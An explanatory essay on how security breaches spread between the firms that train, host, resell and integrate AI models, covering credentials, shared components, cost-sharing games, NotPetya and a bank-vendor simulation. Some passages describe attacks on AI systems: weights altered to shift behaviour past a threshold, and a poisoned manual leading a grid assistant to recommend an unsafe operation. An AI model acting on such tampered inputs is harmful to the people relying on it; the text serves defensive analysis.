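# How security breaches spread between the companies that host, resell and integrate AI models

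## The companies between a model's developer and its user

An AI supply chain is the set of companies, software and data between the training of an AI model and the person who uses it. Most organisations that use large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer written requests) buy access to them as a service, because they lack the specialised chips and engineers needed to run the models themselves. The company that trained the model, the company that runs it and the company whose name is on the product are often three different firms. A security breach at one can spread to another, even if the second firm made no mistake.

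A model developer trains a model and sets the terms on which others may offer it. Training produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. A cloud host rents out computers or sells access to models that run on them through a managed service. An inference provider runs models, mostly ones with published weights, and sells their answers by the request ("inference" means running a trained model). A gateway is software or a service that passes requests to several model providers and holds the access keys for them. A reseller sells access to a model that someone else runs, with or without permission. An integrator builds a model into a product or a customer's systems but does not run the model itself. One firm may fill several of these roles.

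*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 security studies, lists six kinds of asset that attackers could target: the model itself, the application's instructions and logic, the users' data, the data for training and customisation, the model's intended behaviour, and the service's resources (computing power, quotas and billing).

### One request, four arrangements

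Suppose an insurer offers its customers a claims assistant built by a software firm, the integrator. A customer types a question about water damage. The firm's code adds standing instructions and a few pages of the customer's policy, then sends the combined text, called the prompt, to a model. The code also sends an API key, a secret string that the model service uses to identify which account to charge.

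In the simplest arrangement, the prompt goes straight to the developer's service. The developer checks the key, runs the model, counts the tokens (the word fragments by which such services charge) and returns an answer. It controls the weights and can keep the prompt and the answer for as long as its terms allow. If the software firm has fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on old claims files, the developer has those files too.

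The firm may instead buy the same model through a managed service at a cloud host, such as Amazon Bedrock. According to *Data protection*, by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the host keeps a separate account for each developer in each region and copies the developer's software into it. The developer has no access to that account, so it cannot see the logs or customers' prompts. AWS protects the infrastructure, while customers remain responsible for their own credentials and settings. An intruder who breached the developer would find no Bedrock prompts, but the host now also has a copy of the model, the developer's most valuable property.

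A customer who pays a cloud host for access to a model may be trusting a different company with the text. AWS customers can also reach Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through Claude Platform on AWS. AWS says that it supplies the login, access control and billing for this product, while Anthropic runs the models. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes a variant in which Claude runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud but Anthropic operates the inference and processes the data. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that Foundry has another option, which sends prompts to Anthropic's infrastructure. These arrangements can also change. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* placed the processing outside AWS's boundary at launch. Anthropic now states that it uses AWS infrastructure, except that it might still process data elsewhere for workspaces created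 before 18 September 2026.

An inference provider can run a model without the developer's involvement if the developer has published the weights. Because these weights are public, the data worth protecting at such a provider belongs mostly to its customers: their prompts, fine-tuning files and fine-tuned weights.

A gateway or reseller can sit in front of any of these. The software firm sends its prompt to the gateway with a key the gateway issued. The gateway replaces that key with its own key for the service behind it and forwards the request, so it handles every prompt and answer in readable form. Some firms run gateway software themselves, which lets them keep control of their keys but leaves them dependent on whoever writes the software.

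The table sets out who holds what. The column on training data applies only where the customer has had a model fine-tuned.

| Arrangement | Weights | Keys | Prompts and logs | Customer's training data | Product code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer issues them, integrator stores them | Developer, integrator | Developer | Integrator |
| Managed service at a cloud host | Developer, with a copy at the host | Host issues them, integrator stores them | Host, integrator | Host | Integrator |
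| Published weights at an inference provider | Anyone; the provider runs a copy | Provider issues them, integrator stores them | Provider, integrator | Provider, with the adapted weights | Integrator |
| Gateway or reseller in front | Whoever runs the model | Gateway holds those for the model service, integrator stores one for the gateway | Gateway, whoever runs the model, integrator | Whoever runs the model | Integrator |

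### How a breach crosses from one company to the next

A trust boundary is the point where one organisation's control ends and it must rely on another's. Zhou and colleagues identify five in a model service: between the caller and the interface, between customers who share a machine, between trusted instructions and outside text within a single prompt, between customer and provider, and between the provider and its own suppliers. They observe that most research on models avoids the boundary between customer and provider by assuming the provider can be trusted. Of the 120 studies they surveyed, 44.2% concern the model's behaviour, for instance whether users can persuade it to break its rules. Only 13.3% concern whether the service delivers what it sold, whether it stays available at a bounded cost, and whether anyone can audit it afterwards. The true imbalance is probably larger, since the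 survey only sampled the work on behaviour but tried to cover the other topics completely.

Four routes lead across these lines.

The simplest way for a breach to spread is through a held credential, a key or password that one company issues to another or stores with it. If a software firm keeps the model keys of sixty insurers in one settings database, an intruder who copies the database can run up charges on all sixty accounts. The keys won't look suspicious to the model service because they are genuine.

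Delegated access is permission that a user gives one service to act for them in another. The user usually grants it by logging in and clicking "allow", which gives the first service an OAuth token, a string that it can then use in place of a password. An employee of the insurer might connect a meeting-notes assistant to the company's shared drive. The notes company now stores a token that opens the drive, and a thief who steals it may need neither her password nor the code on her phone. AI products ask for a lot of this permission because an assistant is more useful when it can read the user's documents. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), a report on an industry meeting about software supply chains, records participants' worry that connectors that let AI agents into internal systems lengthen the supply chain in ways that are hard to see or manage.

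A shared component is software, a model file or infrastructure that many organisations depend on. For example, the software firm, a hospital and a games studio might all install the same free program for counting tokens. If an attacker takes over the maintainer's account and publishes a malicious update, all three could be running the attacker's code by the end of the day, even though they have no dealings with one another.

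Breaches can also spread through shared infrastructure that separates customers weakly. An inference provider might run the insurer's fine-tuned model and a rival's on the same machine, and a fault in the partition could let the rival read the insurer's claims files. Sharing keeps these services cheap, so providers are always tempted to share more. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of 17 commercial services in late 2024 that looked for prompt caching, a technique that saves work when a new prompt opens with the same text as an earlier one. The auditors detected it at eight services, seven of which shared the cache between users. The service responds faster when a prompt's opening is cached, so response times can confirm a guess about what another customer wrote. This reveals much less than access to a customer's files would, but it still exposes one customer's data to another.

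A different party can close each route. The issuer of a stolen key can cancel it immediately. A user or their employer can revoke a token, but only if someone remembers it exists. Each company that installed a poisoned update has to remove it itself, and only the operator of a shared machine can fix the separation between its customers.

The blast radius of a compromised point is everything an intruder can reach from it. A key that works for one model, with a spending limit of $500, has a small blast radius. A gateway that holds keys to five model services for each of forty customers could expose 200 keys, plus any prompts it has logged. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that systems that build and publish software are worse still, because a single one may assemble the program images, publish the packages, export the model files and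 put new versions into service.

### When two companies' rules do not match

A policy gap is a difference between two connected organisations' rules that lets through something at least one of them forbids. It can create exposure without an intruder. Suppose the insurer forbids anyone to keep its customers' text for longer than a day, but the software firm uses a gateway that keeps prompts for ninety days to trace faults. The gateway's staff have followed its rules, but thieves who break in ten weeks after a prompt is sent would find text that the insurer's rule required to be deleted after a day.

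Rules for keeping prompts vary between models even on a single cloud host. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the host keeps traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days if an automatic classifier flags it, but keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with exceptions for some eligible customers. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to the Fable models. AWS staff do the review, and the text does not go to Anthropic. A customer that has set its account to zero retention and requests one of these models gets an error message unless AWS has approved an exemption. The error alerts the customer to the conflict, but the zero-retention setting covers only one region at a time, and any region the customer forgets to configure uses each model's default.

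In other cases, the customer has to notice the mismatch without help. InfoQ (2026) reports that automatic safeguards can flag content for review by Anthropic's staff even when Claude runs on Azure, so text can leave the Azure boundary in exceptional cases. It also quotes a practitioner on Reddit whose client, a big Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how the service handles data. This is a single anonymous remark, but it shows that a customer can refuse to use a supplier whose rules conflict with its own.

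### What AI adds to an ordinary software supply chain

Much of this would be true of any online service. Companies have stored one another's passwords and installed one another's code for decades, and AI companies do both on a large scale. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, from data collection to serving a model, and traced what each project depends on. The projects have 4,664 direct dependencies, which lead in turn to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. For every line in the chosen projects, packages that nobody chose directly add nearly four more. A company need not run all 48 projects, so the total illustrates the scale but doesn't measure any one firm. However, the count leaves out the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components.

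Model files are the new element. An engineer can read a program, compare two versions of it, or rebuild it from source and check that the result matches, but none of these methods works for a model's weights. Cesarano and Monperrus separate "symbolic" artifacts, whose behaviour follows from written logic, from "trained" ones, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection. Repeating the same training procedure on the same machines gives different weights, because tiny differences in the order of calculations build up over millions of steps. A hash, the short fingerprint that changes if a file changes, can therefore show that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher's training cluster was uncompromised when it produced the file. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an industry paper, adds that an attacker who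 alters a few weights may cause little noticeable change until, at some threshold, the model behaves very differently.

Some model files also carry ordinary code that runs as soon as someone loads them, and here scanners do help. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched public code for the names of 16,977 models that a security database had flagged for this and other faults. All were on Hugging Face, the largest public catalogue of models. The search found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in more than 5,000 code repositories. One small text classifier appeared in 449 repositories, and other people had fine-tuned 24 further models from it. These results do not prove that any flagged model was malicious or that anyone ran it. The paper also extracted usage patterns from 1,156 Python files and found no sign in them of developers checking where a model came from.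 *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the same three researchers, analysed 753 posts in which developers discussed security problems, and found that problems with models and data often had no concrete fix.

While a typical web server's log records addresses and times, a model service's log may hold the insurer's policy pages, the customer's account of the flood and the firm's private instructions, all in plain language, because the model needs them to answer. Safety rules can increase how much is stored. For example, the 30 days of Fable traffic at AWS is kept so that someone can look for abuse.

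Thieves can resell stolen keys even if they have no interest in the victim's data, because running a large model is expensive and the service charges by use. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) names direct financial loss as one consequence of exposed keys. The trade in stolen access is called LLMjacking.

### Why nobody sees the whole chain

In the claims assistant, the developer knows how it trained the model but may never see the insurer's prompts. The host sees the prompts but cannot tell which ones the insurer's rules forbid. The software firm knows its own code and takes the rest on trust. Neumann and Singh's central argument in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) is that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages. They give two further reasons why inspecting components one by one is not enough. Components alter one another's effects,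 so a fault may appear only in a particular combination. The combination also changes while the system runs, especially when an AI agent picks its own tools for each task. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, but the restricted view it describes follows directly from which company runs each component.

A customer has little means of checking even whether it got the model it paid for. Zhou and colleagues define service integrity by two exact conditions. For every request, the distribution of the service's possible answers must lie within an agreed distance of the contracted model's, and the bill must equal the published price applied to the tokens actually consumed. A customer who sees only single answers cannot check either condition. Auditors with the original weights can test the first statistically. In mid-2024 one group did so for four of Meta's Llama models at nine inference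 providers and found that 11 of 31 endpoints gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's published weights. Possible causes include deceit and compressing the weights to save memory, but a customer could not have told which was responsible.

*Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory* (2026) notes that a bank using a cloud service cannot see the software that turns the model's calculations into text. It argues that a single compromise of that software could alter the output for every institution downstream. The argument is based on how these systems are built, not on an actual incident.

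Tracing a fault after the fact is no easier. Cesarano and Monperrus define traceability as the ability to list everything an artifact came from and everything that came from it, and they find that the records do not continue from one company to the next. Their example is LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in it and recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. No software linked the collection to those models, so nobody could list them automatically. Existing systems for signing build records assume that each product has one parent and that repeating a step gives the same result, but a merged model has several parents, and repeating a training run gives a different result. Better record formats could fix this. A harder problem is that companies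 have reasons to keep the records private. Training data may come under licences that forbid disclosure, methods may be trade secrets, and a firm that voluntarily discloses a model's origins may be giving evidence to whoever sues it.

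## Models of how a breach spreads, and what breach data say about them

An integrator that secures its own systems can still lose its customers' data if its gateway is not secure, so its spending on security protects it less than it would if the firm stood alone. Kunreuther and Heal modelled this problem as a small game in *Interdependent Security* (2002; published in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* in 2003). They began with airlines, almost all of which loaded bags from connecting flights without screening them again, and then applied the model to computer networks.

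### Two firms that can infect each other

Two identical firms each decide, without consulting the other, whether to invest in security. Investing costs c and removes the risk p that a breach starts in the firm's own systems. Whether or not a firm invests, an unprotected partner has a probability q of having a breach during the period and passing it on. A firm that is breached loses L in total, however many breaches it has.

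If the partner invests in protection, the firm faces only its own risk. It either pays c for protection or expects to lose pL without it, so it should invest if c < pL.

If the partner does not invest, protection costs the firm c and it still expects to lose qL to the partner's breaches, a total of c + qL. Without protection, the firm expects to lose pL to its own breaches and, in the remaining fraction (1 − p) of cases, qL to its partner's, a total of pL + (1 − p)qL. Investing is cheaper if the first total is smaller, which simplifies to c < pL(1 − q). The extra factor of (1 − q) appears because protection makes no difference when a breach would have spread from the partner anyway.

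Suppose a breach costs 100, p is 0.2, q is 0.5 and protection costs 15. The firm should pay up to 20 if its partner invests, but only up to 10 if its partner does not. The table gives each firm's expected cost.

| | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | A 15, B 15 | A 65, B 20 |
| **A does not invest** | A 20, B 65 | A 60, B 60 |

The outcome is stable if both firms invest or if neither does. When both invest, either firm would raise its own cost from 15 to 20 by stopping. When neither invests, either firm would raise its own cost from 60 to 65 by starting alone. The firms can therefore stay stuck at 60 each, even though both would prefer 15 and neither is making a mistake.

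With these numbers, a firm should invest only if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to do the same. An AI company often has little to base that judgement on, because it can't see inside the firms it depends on.

If the price of protection rises to 30, each firm does better by not investing, whatever the other does. Each therefore ends up with costs of 60, when it would have had costs of 30 if both had invested. Kunreuther and Heal point out that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which assuring a firm that the other will invest is no longer enough to make it invest, because it would save money by letting the other one pay.

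A q of 0.5 makes the effect easy to see but is too high for two identical firms on a computer network. A partner can only pass on a breach it has had, so Kunreuther and Heal set q no higher than p in their network version. If q is 0.1 in the example, the lower cutoff rises from 10 to 18, and a firm that can buy protection for 15 should do so whatever its partner does.

The trap returns when a firm has many unprotected partners. Each additional one multiplies the cutoff by (1 − q), so with k of them the firm should invest only if c < pL(1 − q)^k. The cutoff is 18 with one such partner, 14.6 with three, about 7 with ten, and less than 1 with thirty. An integrator connected to a cloud host, a gateway and a dozen software tools could therefore reasonably conclude that its own precautions make little difference, even if each connection is fairly safe.

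Airlines face less of this problem because a bomb explodes only once. With more airlines, a dangerous bag has more places to go, so the threat to each airline falls. Even if every unprotected airline were certain to pass on a bomb, the expected loss to a protected airline would approach only 63% of L as the number of airlines grew. A computer virus copies itself, so the expected loss approaches all of L. Stolen keys and prompts are more like the virus, since a thief can use one customer's key without giving up another's.

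Kunreuther and Heal consider several ways to get both firms to invest. In the original example, a fine of more than 5 for failing to invest would be enough, because doing nothing would then cost more than 65. An insurer that covers only one of the firms saves just 10 in expected claims when that firm alone invests, so it has no reason to offer a discount that covers the investment's cost of 15. An insurer that covers both can require both to invest. A trade association could do something similar by telling its members to refuse business from unprotected firms.

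Liability would have a larger effect. A firm that had to pay for the damage it passed on would invest at any cost up to (p + q)L, or 70 in the example. But someone would have to prove where the breach came from. Kunreuther and Heal mention the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, where investigators needed months of forensic work to find out which bag had held the bomb and where that bag's journey began. Records that cover only one company's systems create the same difficulty for AI services.

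### A vendor with many customers

The two firms in the game can hurt each other equally, but a gateway can expose its customers in ways that most customers can't expose the gateway. Suppose a gateway has 100 customers and would lose 100 from a breach, with p again at 0.2. It should spend up to 20 on protection. Each customer would also lose 100 from a breach and has a 0.1 chance of one coming through the gateway, so the customers' expected losses add up to 1,000. Protection that cost 50 would save 1,020 in total, but the gateway has no reason to buy it, because it would keep only 20 of that saving.

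Customers can't get the gateway to invest more in security by investing first themselves. That can work in the two-firm game, where one firm's investment makes the other's more worthwhile, but here nothing customers do to their own systems changes what the gateway gains from investing. The gateway will spend more only if it bears part of their losses, for example because its contracts require it to compensate them or because customers leave after a breach.

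The gateway's decision does affect its customers' decisions, though. Once the gateway invests, the most that a customer should pay for its own protection rises from pL(1 − q) to pL, so some customers who had thought protection pointless will now invest. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) extended the game to firms that differ from one another and found the conditions for "tipping", where a change by a few firms leads others to follow. A vendor with many customers is an obvious candidate to start this process.

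### What sharing a vendor does to the odds

Even if every firm spent the right amount on security, it would still matter how many of them relied on the same vendor. Suppose 100 customers each face a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. In one case, each has its own vendor, and the vendors' breaches are independent. In the other, all 100 share one vendor, and a breach there reaches all of them.

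| | 100 separate vendors | One shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of customers breached per year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of a year with no breach | 13% | 98% |
| Chance that ten or more customers suffer a breach | 0.003% | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 do | Practically zero | 2% |

With separate vendors, a year with ten or more breaches would come about once in 29,000 years. With a shared vendor, a year in which all 100 customers are breached would come about once in 50. The shared vendor looks better most of the time, because 98 years in 100 pass without a breach. Each customer faces a 2% risk a year either way, so one that considers only its own risk has no reason to prefer either arrangement. The difference matters to insurers, regulators and the few firms that specialise in cleaning up after attacks, because they have to deal with the total number of breaches.

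The usual defence of sharing is that a large host can afford better security than 100 small ones. Separate vendors give an average of 100 × 0.02 = 2 breaches a year and a shared one gives 100 × p, so sharing lowers the expected loss even if the host's p is only slightly below 2%. A host four times as safe, at 0.5%, would cut the average from 2 to 0.5.

Even if the host had only a 0.5% chance of being breached each year, all 100 customers would be breached together about once in 200 years. To make a year with ten or more breaches as unlikely as it is with separate vendors, the host would have to be about 580 times as safe as each of them. No realistic improvement would make a simultaneous breach of all 100 as unlikely as it is with independent vendors, because a single breach of the shared host is enough to cause it.

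Whether this outweighs the lower average depends on how losses add up. If 100 breaches at once cost exactly 100 times as much as one, someone who doesn't mind risk need only compare averages. If each costs three times as much when they coincide, perhaps because there are too few specialists to handle them all, the break-even p falls from 2% to about 0.67%. A host with 100 customers is also a more valuable target, so it may face more determined attackers even if its defences are better. Better partitions between customers would reduce both the average number of breaches and the number that can happen at once. If a breach at the host could reach only ten of the 100 customers, the average would fall to 0.2 a year even at the original 2%.

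The calculation also understates the chance that separate vendors are all breached in the same year, because it treats their breaches as independent. Many vendors may run the same software or rent machines from the same cloud. Suppose a quarter of each customer's 2% risk comes from one component that all the vendors use. The chance that every customer suffers a breach in the same year is then 0.5%, even though no two customers share a vendor. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water, calls this common-mode risk. A company that buys from two model services to spread its risk may gain less than it expects if both depend on the same host.

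### NotPetya and the customers of the firms it hit

Real attacks give some idea of how far the damage spreads. On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that made computers unusable. It entered through a shared component, accounting software that companies in Ukraine used for their tax reports. At multinational firms with a Ukrainian subsidiary, the boundary between the local office and the rest of the firm's systems then failed, and NotPetya spread through their networks elsewhere.

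*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that the attack had hit directly. Together they reported costs of about $1.8 billion, with individual costs ranging from $670 million at the drug company Merck to $15 million at the advertising group WPP. WPP suffered less damage because it had not fully integrated its computer systems, which limited how far the attack could spread. Nuance, whose cloud service transcribed dictation for hospitals, was the most similar of the eight to an AI host. It lost $68 million in revenue and spent another $24 million on repairs.

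The researchers then used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of these firms. They compared the customers' profits from 2014 to 2018 with those of similarly sized companies in the same industry and country that had not bought from the eight firms. After the attack, the customers' annual operating profit fell by 1.3% of their total assets relative to the comparison group, which is about a quarter of the profit a typical firm in the sample made. The researchers conservatively estimated the total loss at $7.3 billion, four times what the directly hit companies reported.

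This fits the case of the vendor with many customers. If the estimate is right, the firms that NotPetya hit bore only a fifth of the combined loss. But the estimate is uncertain, because the standard error on the 1.3% is 0.6%. The true effect could plausibly be close to zero or nearly twice as large.

Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the suppliers of the eight firms or on the customers of their customers. The damage was concentrated among direct customers with few other suppliers. Many of those affected drew on savings and bank credit to maintain investment and employment. They also became more likely to find new suppliers and drop the ones that had failed them, so vendors can lose business because of their customers' losses, but only after those losses have occurred.

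The study does not measure q, because it tracks lost profits rather than infections. A shop whose goods were stuck in a port could lose money without any malicious code on its own computers. In his discussion of *Pirates without Borders*, Gofman (2020) distinguishes three channels that could link the companies: lost sales, a shortage of trade credit, and connections between their computer systems. Only the last corresponds to infection in Kunreuther and Heal's game.

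The fourfold ratio therefore applies better to an AI host that stops working than to one that leaks data. If the host of an insurer's claims assistant goes offline for three weeks, the insurer has to process claims some other way and may lose business, much as Maersk's customers did when the shipping company's systems failed. If a thief copies the insurer's prompts from the host, the assistant keeps working and the insurer's profits may not change that year. Crosignani and colleagues note that data breaches usually leave a firm's operations running, which is why they studied a more disruptive kind of attack.

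Their sample also leaves out much of the damage. They excluded firms in Ukraine, where NotPetya did the most harm, along with hospitals, government agencies and unlisted companies. An unlisted firm that was badly hit but told nobody would be missing, and its customers might be in the comparison group, which would make the measured effect too small.

### What breach counts record

Counts of breaches cover far more organisations in less detail. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between October 2024 and November 2025, using data from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurance brokers. A third party was involved in 48% of these breaches. The share was 30% in the previous edition and 15% in the one before that, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

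The "third party" category, which rose from 15% to 48% over two editions, is broad. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026), a blog post on the full report, lists the three kinds of case it includes. An attacker may get in through a flaw in a product the victim bought, steal the victim's data from a vendor that stores it, or use a vendor's connection to enter the victim's own network. An attack can combine these, for example by taking login tokens from a connected vendor and using them to collect the victim's data from another vendor.

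In many of the product cases, the vendor may not have been breached, because an attacker who finds a flaw in widely used software can break into its users one by one without touching the company that made it. Such attacks also became more common. Munera reports that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. Part of the growth in third-party breaches may therefore reflect unpatched software. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), labels the whole 48% "third-party supply chain breaches", which makes it easy to mistake for a measure of how often breaches spread from vendors to their customers.

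The share was 61% in manufacturing, 40% in education, 34% in finance and 32% in healthcare. Verizon warns that reporting rules and sample sizes also vary between industries, so the lower shares in finance and healthcare may not mean that banks and hospitals choose their suppliers more carefully.

None of these percentages is an estimate of q. Estimating q would require counting all the breaches at vendors and finding out how many reached each customer. Verizon's figure is instead the share of organisations' breaches that involved a third party. Vendors whose breaches never reached a customer can't appear as the third party in another organisation's case. The figure is also a poor measure of concentration, because 100 breaches through 100 vendors and 100 breaches through one vendor could produce the same percentage.

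Verizon counts an event as a breach only if data is confirmed to have been disclosed to someone unauthorised, which excludes some of the most relevant events. An attack like NotPetya, which was meant to paralyse computers, could fall outside this definition despite causing billions of dollars of damage. Using a stolen model key to run up a company's bill does not in itself disclose data. Conflicting access rules can let text reach people who should not see it without any break-in for an investigator to find.

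Other cases go unrecognised. Verizon describes a culture of secrecy around breaches and says that investigators often lack the details of an incident. A company can name a vendor as the source only if it knows that the vendor had its data. This is a particular problem with AI services, because staff often sign up for them without telling anyone. Of the people who use AI services on company devices, 67% use non-company accounts. Source code is what they most often upload in violation of company rules. If one of those services lost the code, the employer might not realise that its code had been exposed.

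The same data offer some evidence on whether vendors are well defended. Only 23% of the third-party organisations in one of Verizon's datasets had fully corrected missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) on their cloud accounts. Resolving half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. Verizon does not separate large AI hosts from small suppliers, so these figures are not proof that the hosts are careless, but they are a reason not to assume that a vendor's p is lower than its customers'.

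### A simulated attack on banks' AI vendors

Few measurements exist of how AI vendors affect one another, so researchers have turned to simulation. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, September 2026) simulates a banking system that relies on AI companies for work such as detecting fraud and deciding who gets credit. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells software to banks. The network is entirely synthetic, with 60 AI vendors, 220 banks, 2,476 links between vendors and the banks they serve, and 1,400 financial links among the banks. A few big vendors serve many more banks than the rest. The largest serves 194 of the 220, and the median vendor serves 32.

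The simulation runs for 25 to 30 days and begins with one compromised vendor. Each day, that vendor has a 10% chance of infecting each other vendor with which it shares a bank, and an 18% chance of recovering. While compromised, it can also impair the banks it serves. The chance of impairment rises with a bank's reliance on the vendor and on AI in general, and each impairment adds between 0.10 and 0.35 to the bank's score, which runs from 0 to 1. A bank whose score reaches 0.40 begins to pass losses to the banks with financial exposure to it. A bank fails when the losses it receives exceed 94% of its regulatory capital, which it must hold to absorb losses.

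Leytes ran the simulation 150 times, starting from vendors of differing importance. The averages were as follows.

| Vendor first compromised | Vendors compromised at peak | Banks impaired at peak | Bank failures | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most critical | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| Middle | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| Least critical | 6 | 12 | 0 | $0 |

The top loss is roughly 3% of the simulated banks' total assets and more than eight times the loss for the middle group, although the top vendors' criticality scores are only about three times as high. Starting with two of the most important vendors raised the loss to about $3,000 billion. Doubling the time vendors took to repair their systems raised the single-vendor loss to $2,342 billion.

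These amounts depend heavily on assumptions that nobody has checked against real attacks, and Leytes says the amounts are not forecasts for any actual institution. The most important assumption is how vendors infect each other. An average vendor shares at least one bank with 41 of the other 59. A compromised vendor that infects each of those 41 at a rate of 10% a day and recovers in about five and a half days would infect about 23 of them if none were already infected. An outbreak that spreads this fast will reach most of a group of 60 vendors.

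In practice, however, an intruder can move between two vendors with a common customer only through some path between them, such as a stored key, shared code or a common login system. Leytes acknowledges this as one of the paper's main weaknesses. If most pairs of vendors have no such path, the simulation greatly exaggerates the spread. If many secretly depend on one login provider, the risk could be serious but would follow a different pattern.

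In the simulation, every kind of attack also impairs a bank in the same way, whether the vendor goes offline, gives corrupted answers or loses customer data. That is reasonable for an outage but much less so for stolen data, which can harm a bank's customers badly without stopping the bank from operating or repaying what it owes.

Leytes compares the fall of ten randomly chosen minor vendors at once with the fall of a single top vendor. When the ten minor vendors fell, about 27 banks suffered at the peak and the average loss was close to zero. When the top vendor fell, 128 banks suffered. Leytes takes this as evidence that the concentration of vendors matters more than their number. But the ten minor vendors together serve a much smaller part of the system than the top one, which weakens that evidence. A fair test would give the same banks the same services, once through a single large vendor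 and once through many small ones, and would also vary how well each vendor was defended.

The paper includes a tool meant to warn regulators which vendors could set off a cascade. Given one vendor that would and one that would not, it ranks the first higher about 82% of the time, slightly better than a standard method's rate of about 80%. Both learned from simulated events based on the same assumptions, which may not hold for real vendors.

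Data from NotPetya can't show whether losses would pass from bank to bank in this way, because Crosignani and colleagues removed financial firms from their sample. Their finding that losses stopped with the direct customers concerns businesses that buy goods and services from one another. Banks also owe each other money, which gives losses another route. Leytes found that this route mattered. With 50% more links between the banks, the smallest loss among the worst 5% of runs was 31% higher, and with 50% fewer links it was 22% lower.

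An AI service can also spread harm while everything appears to work. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical electricity company whose staff diagnose faults with a vendor's AI assistant, which looks up answers in technical manuals and maintenance records. An attacker alters one of those sources at another company, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a switching operation that looks routine but is unsafe. A tired operator who has the authority to refuse approves it, which strains neighbouring parts of the grid, while other automated tools pick up the same wrong information. The harm spreads without any malicious program moving between the companies' computers. The scenario has no probabilities attached, but it includes the operator's decision, which was the last chance for someone to stop the harm. Neither the two-firm game nor the bank simulation includes such a decision.

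## When access rules that are safe apart become unsafe together

Kunreuther and Heal's game and Leytes's simulation both begin with a breach. People can also gain access they should not have when every system works as intended, by combining permissions that different companies granted for different reasons. *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation* (Gong and Qian, 1994) studies this problem and gives the example of a corporation that buys a research organisation. At the research organisation, Alice, a supervisor, can read Bob's files, but Bob can't read hers. At the corporation, Diana can read the files of her boss, Charles. After the purchase, it seems natural to let Charles read Alice's project papers. If someone also lets Bob into Diana's filing cabinet, he can reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles.

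Gong and Qian set two requirements for connecting systems safely. The principle of autonomy requires that any access a system permits internally remain possible after the connection. The principle of security requires that any access a system forbids internally remain impossible, even by an indirect route. New access between systems is acceptable unless someone has explicitly prohibited it.

### Two links that are safe only separately

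Suppose an integrator's engineers may act as contractors, but its contractors may not act as engineers. At a cloud host, operators may act as viewers, who can only read status pages, but viewers may not act as operators. The companies then consider two links:

- Link 1 would let the integrator's contractors act as the host's operators, so that they could restart a model at night.
- Link 2 would let the host's viewers act as the integrator's engineers, so that the host's support staff could investigate faults.

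The table shows which other roles each person could take on.

| Starting role | No links | Link 1 only | Link 2 only | Both links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Contractor | Contractor, operator, viewer | Contractor | All |
| Contractor | None | Operator, viewer | None | All, **including engineer** |
| Operator | Viewer | Viewer | Viewer, engineer, contractor | All |
| Viewer | None | None | Engineer, contractor | All, **including operator** |

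With link 1 alone, the integrator's staff can enter the host's system, but no path leads back, so neither company's internal rules change. Link 2 alone is safe for the same reason. With both links, a contractor can act as an operator, an operator as a viewer, a viewer as an engineer, and an engineer as a contractor. All four roles therefore have the same powers, although nobody has broken a rule or stolen a password.

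Dropping either link would solve the problem. Each link alone adds four permissions to the original two, so the companies have to decide which link they need more.

### Checking links and choosing between them

Gong and Qian proved that a computer can check a proposed set of links efficiently. It follows every chain of permissions to its end and looks for any access inside a company that the company's own rules did not already allow. The number of steps grows at most with the cube of the number of users and roles, so 1,000 of them would take roughly a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

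If the set fails the check, someone has to decide which links to drop. Gong and Qian proved that finding the largest safe set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Forty proposed links have about a trillion possible subsets. Finding the arrangement that permits the most access, counting indirect routes, is also NP-complete. Keeping the most links can conflict with permitting the most access, because a single link may open more indirect routes than two others combined.

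A simpler method is to add links one at a time and reject any that would break a rule. This is fast and always gives a safe set to which no other proposed link can be added. However, accepting one link early may block two more useful links later. Gong and Qian also showed that no fast method is guaranteed to come within a fixed number of links of the best answer, unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly.

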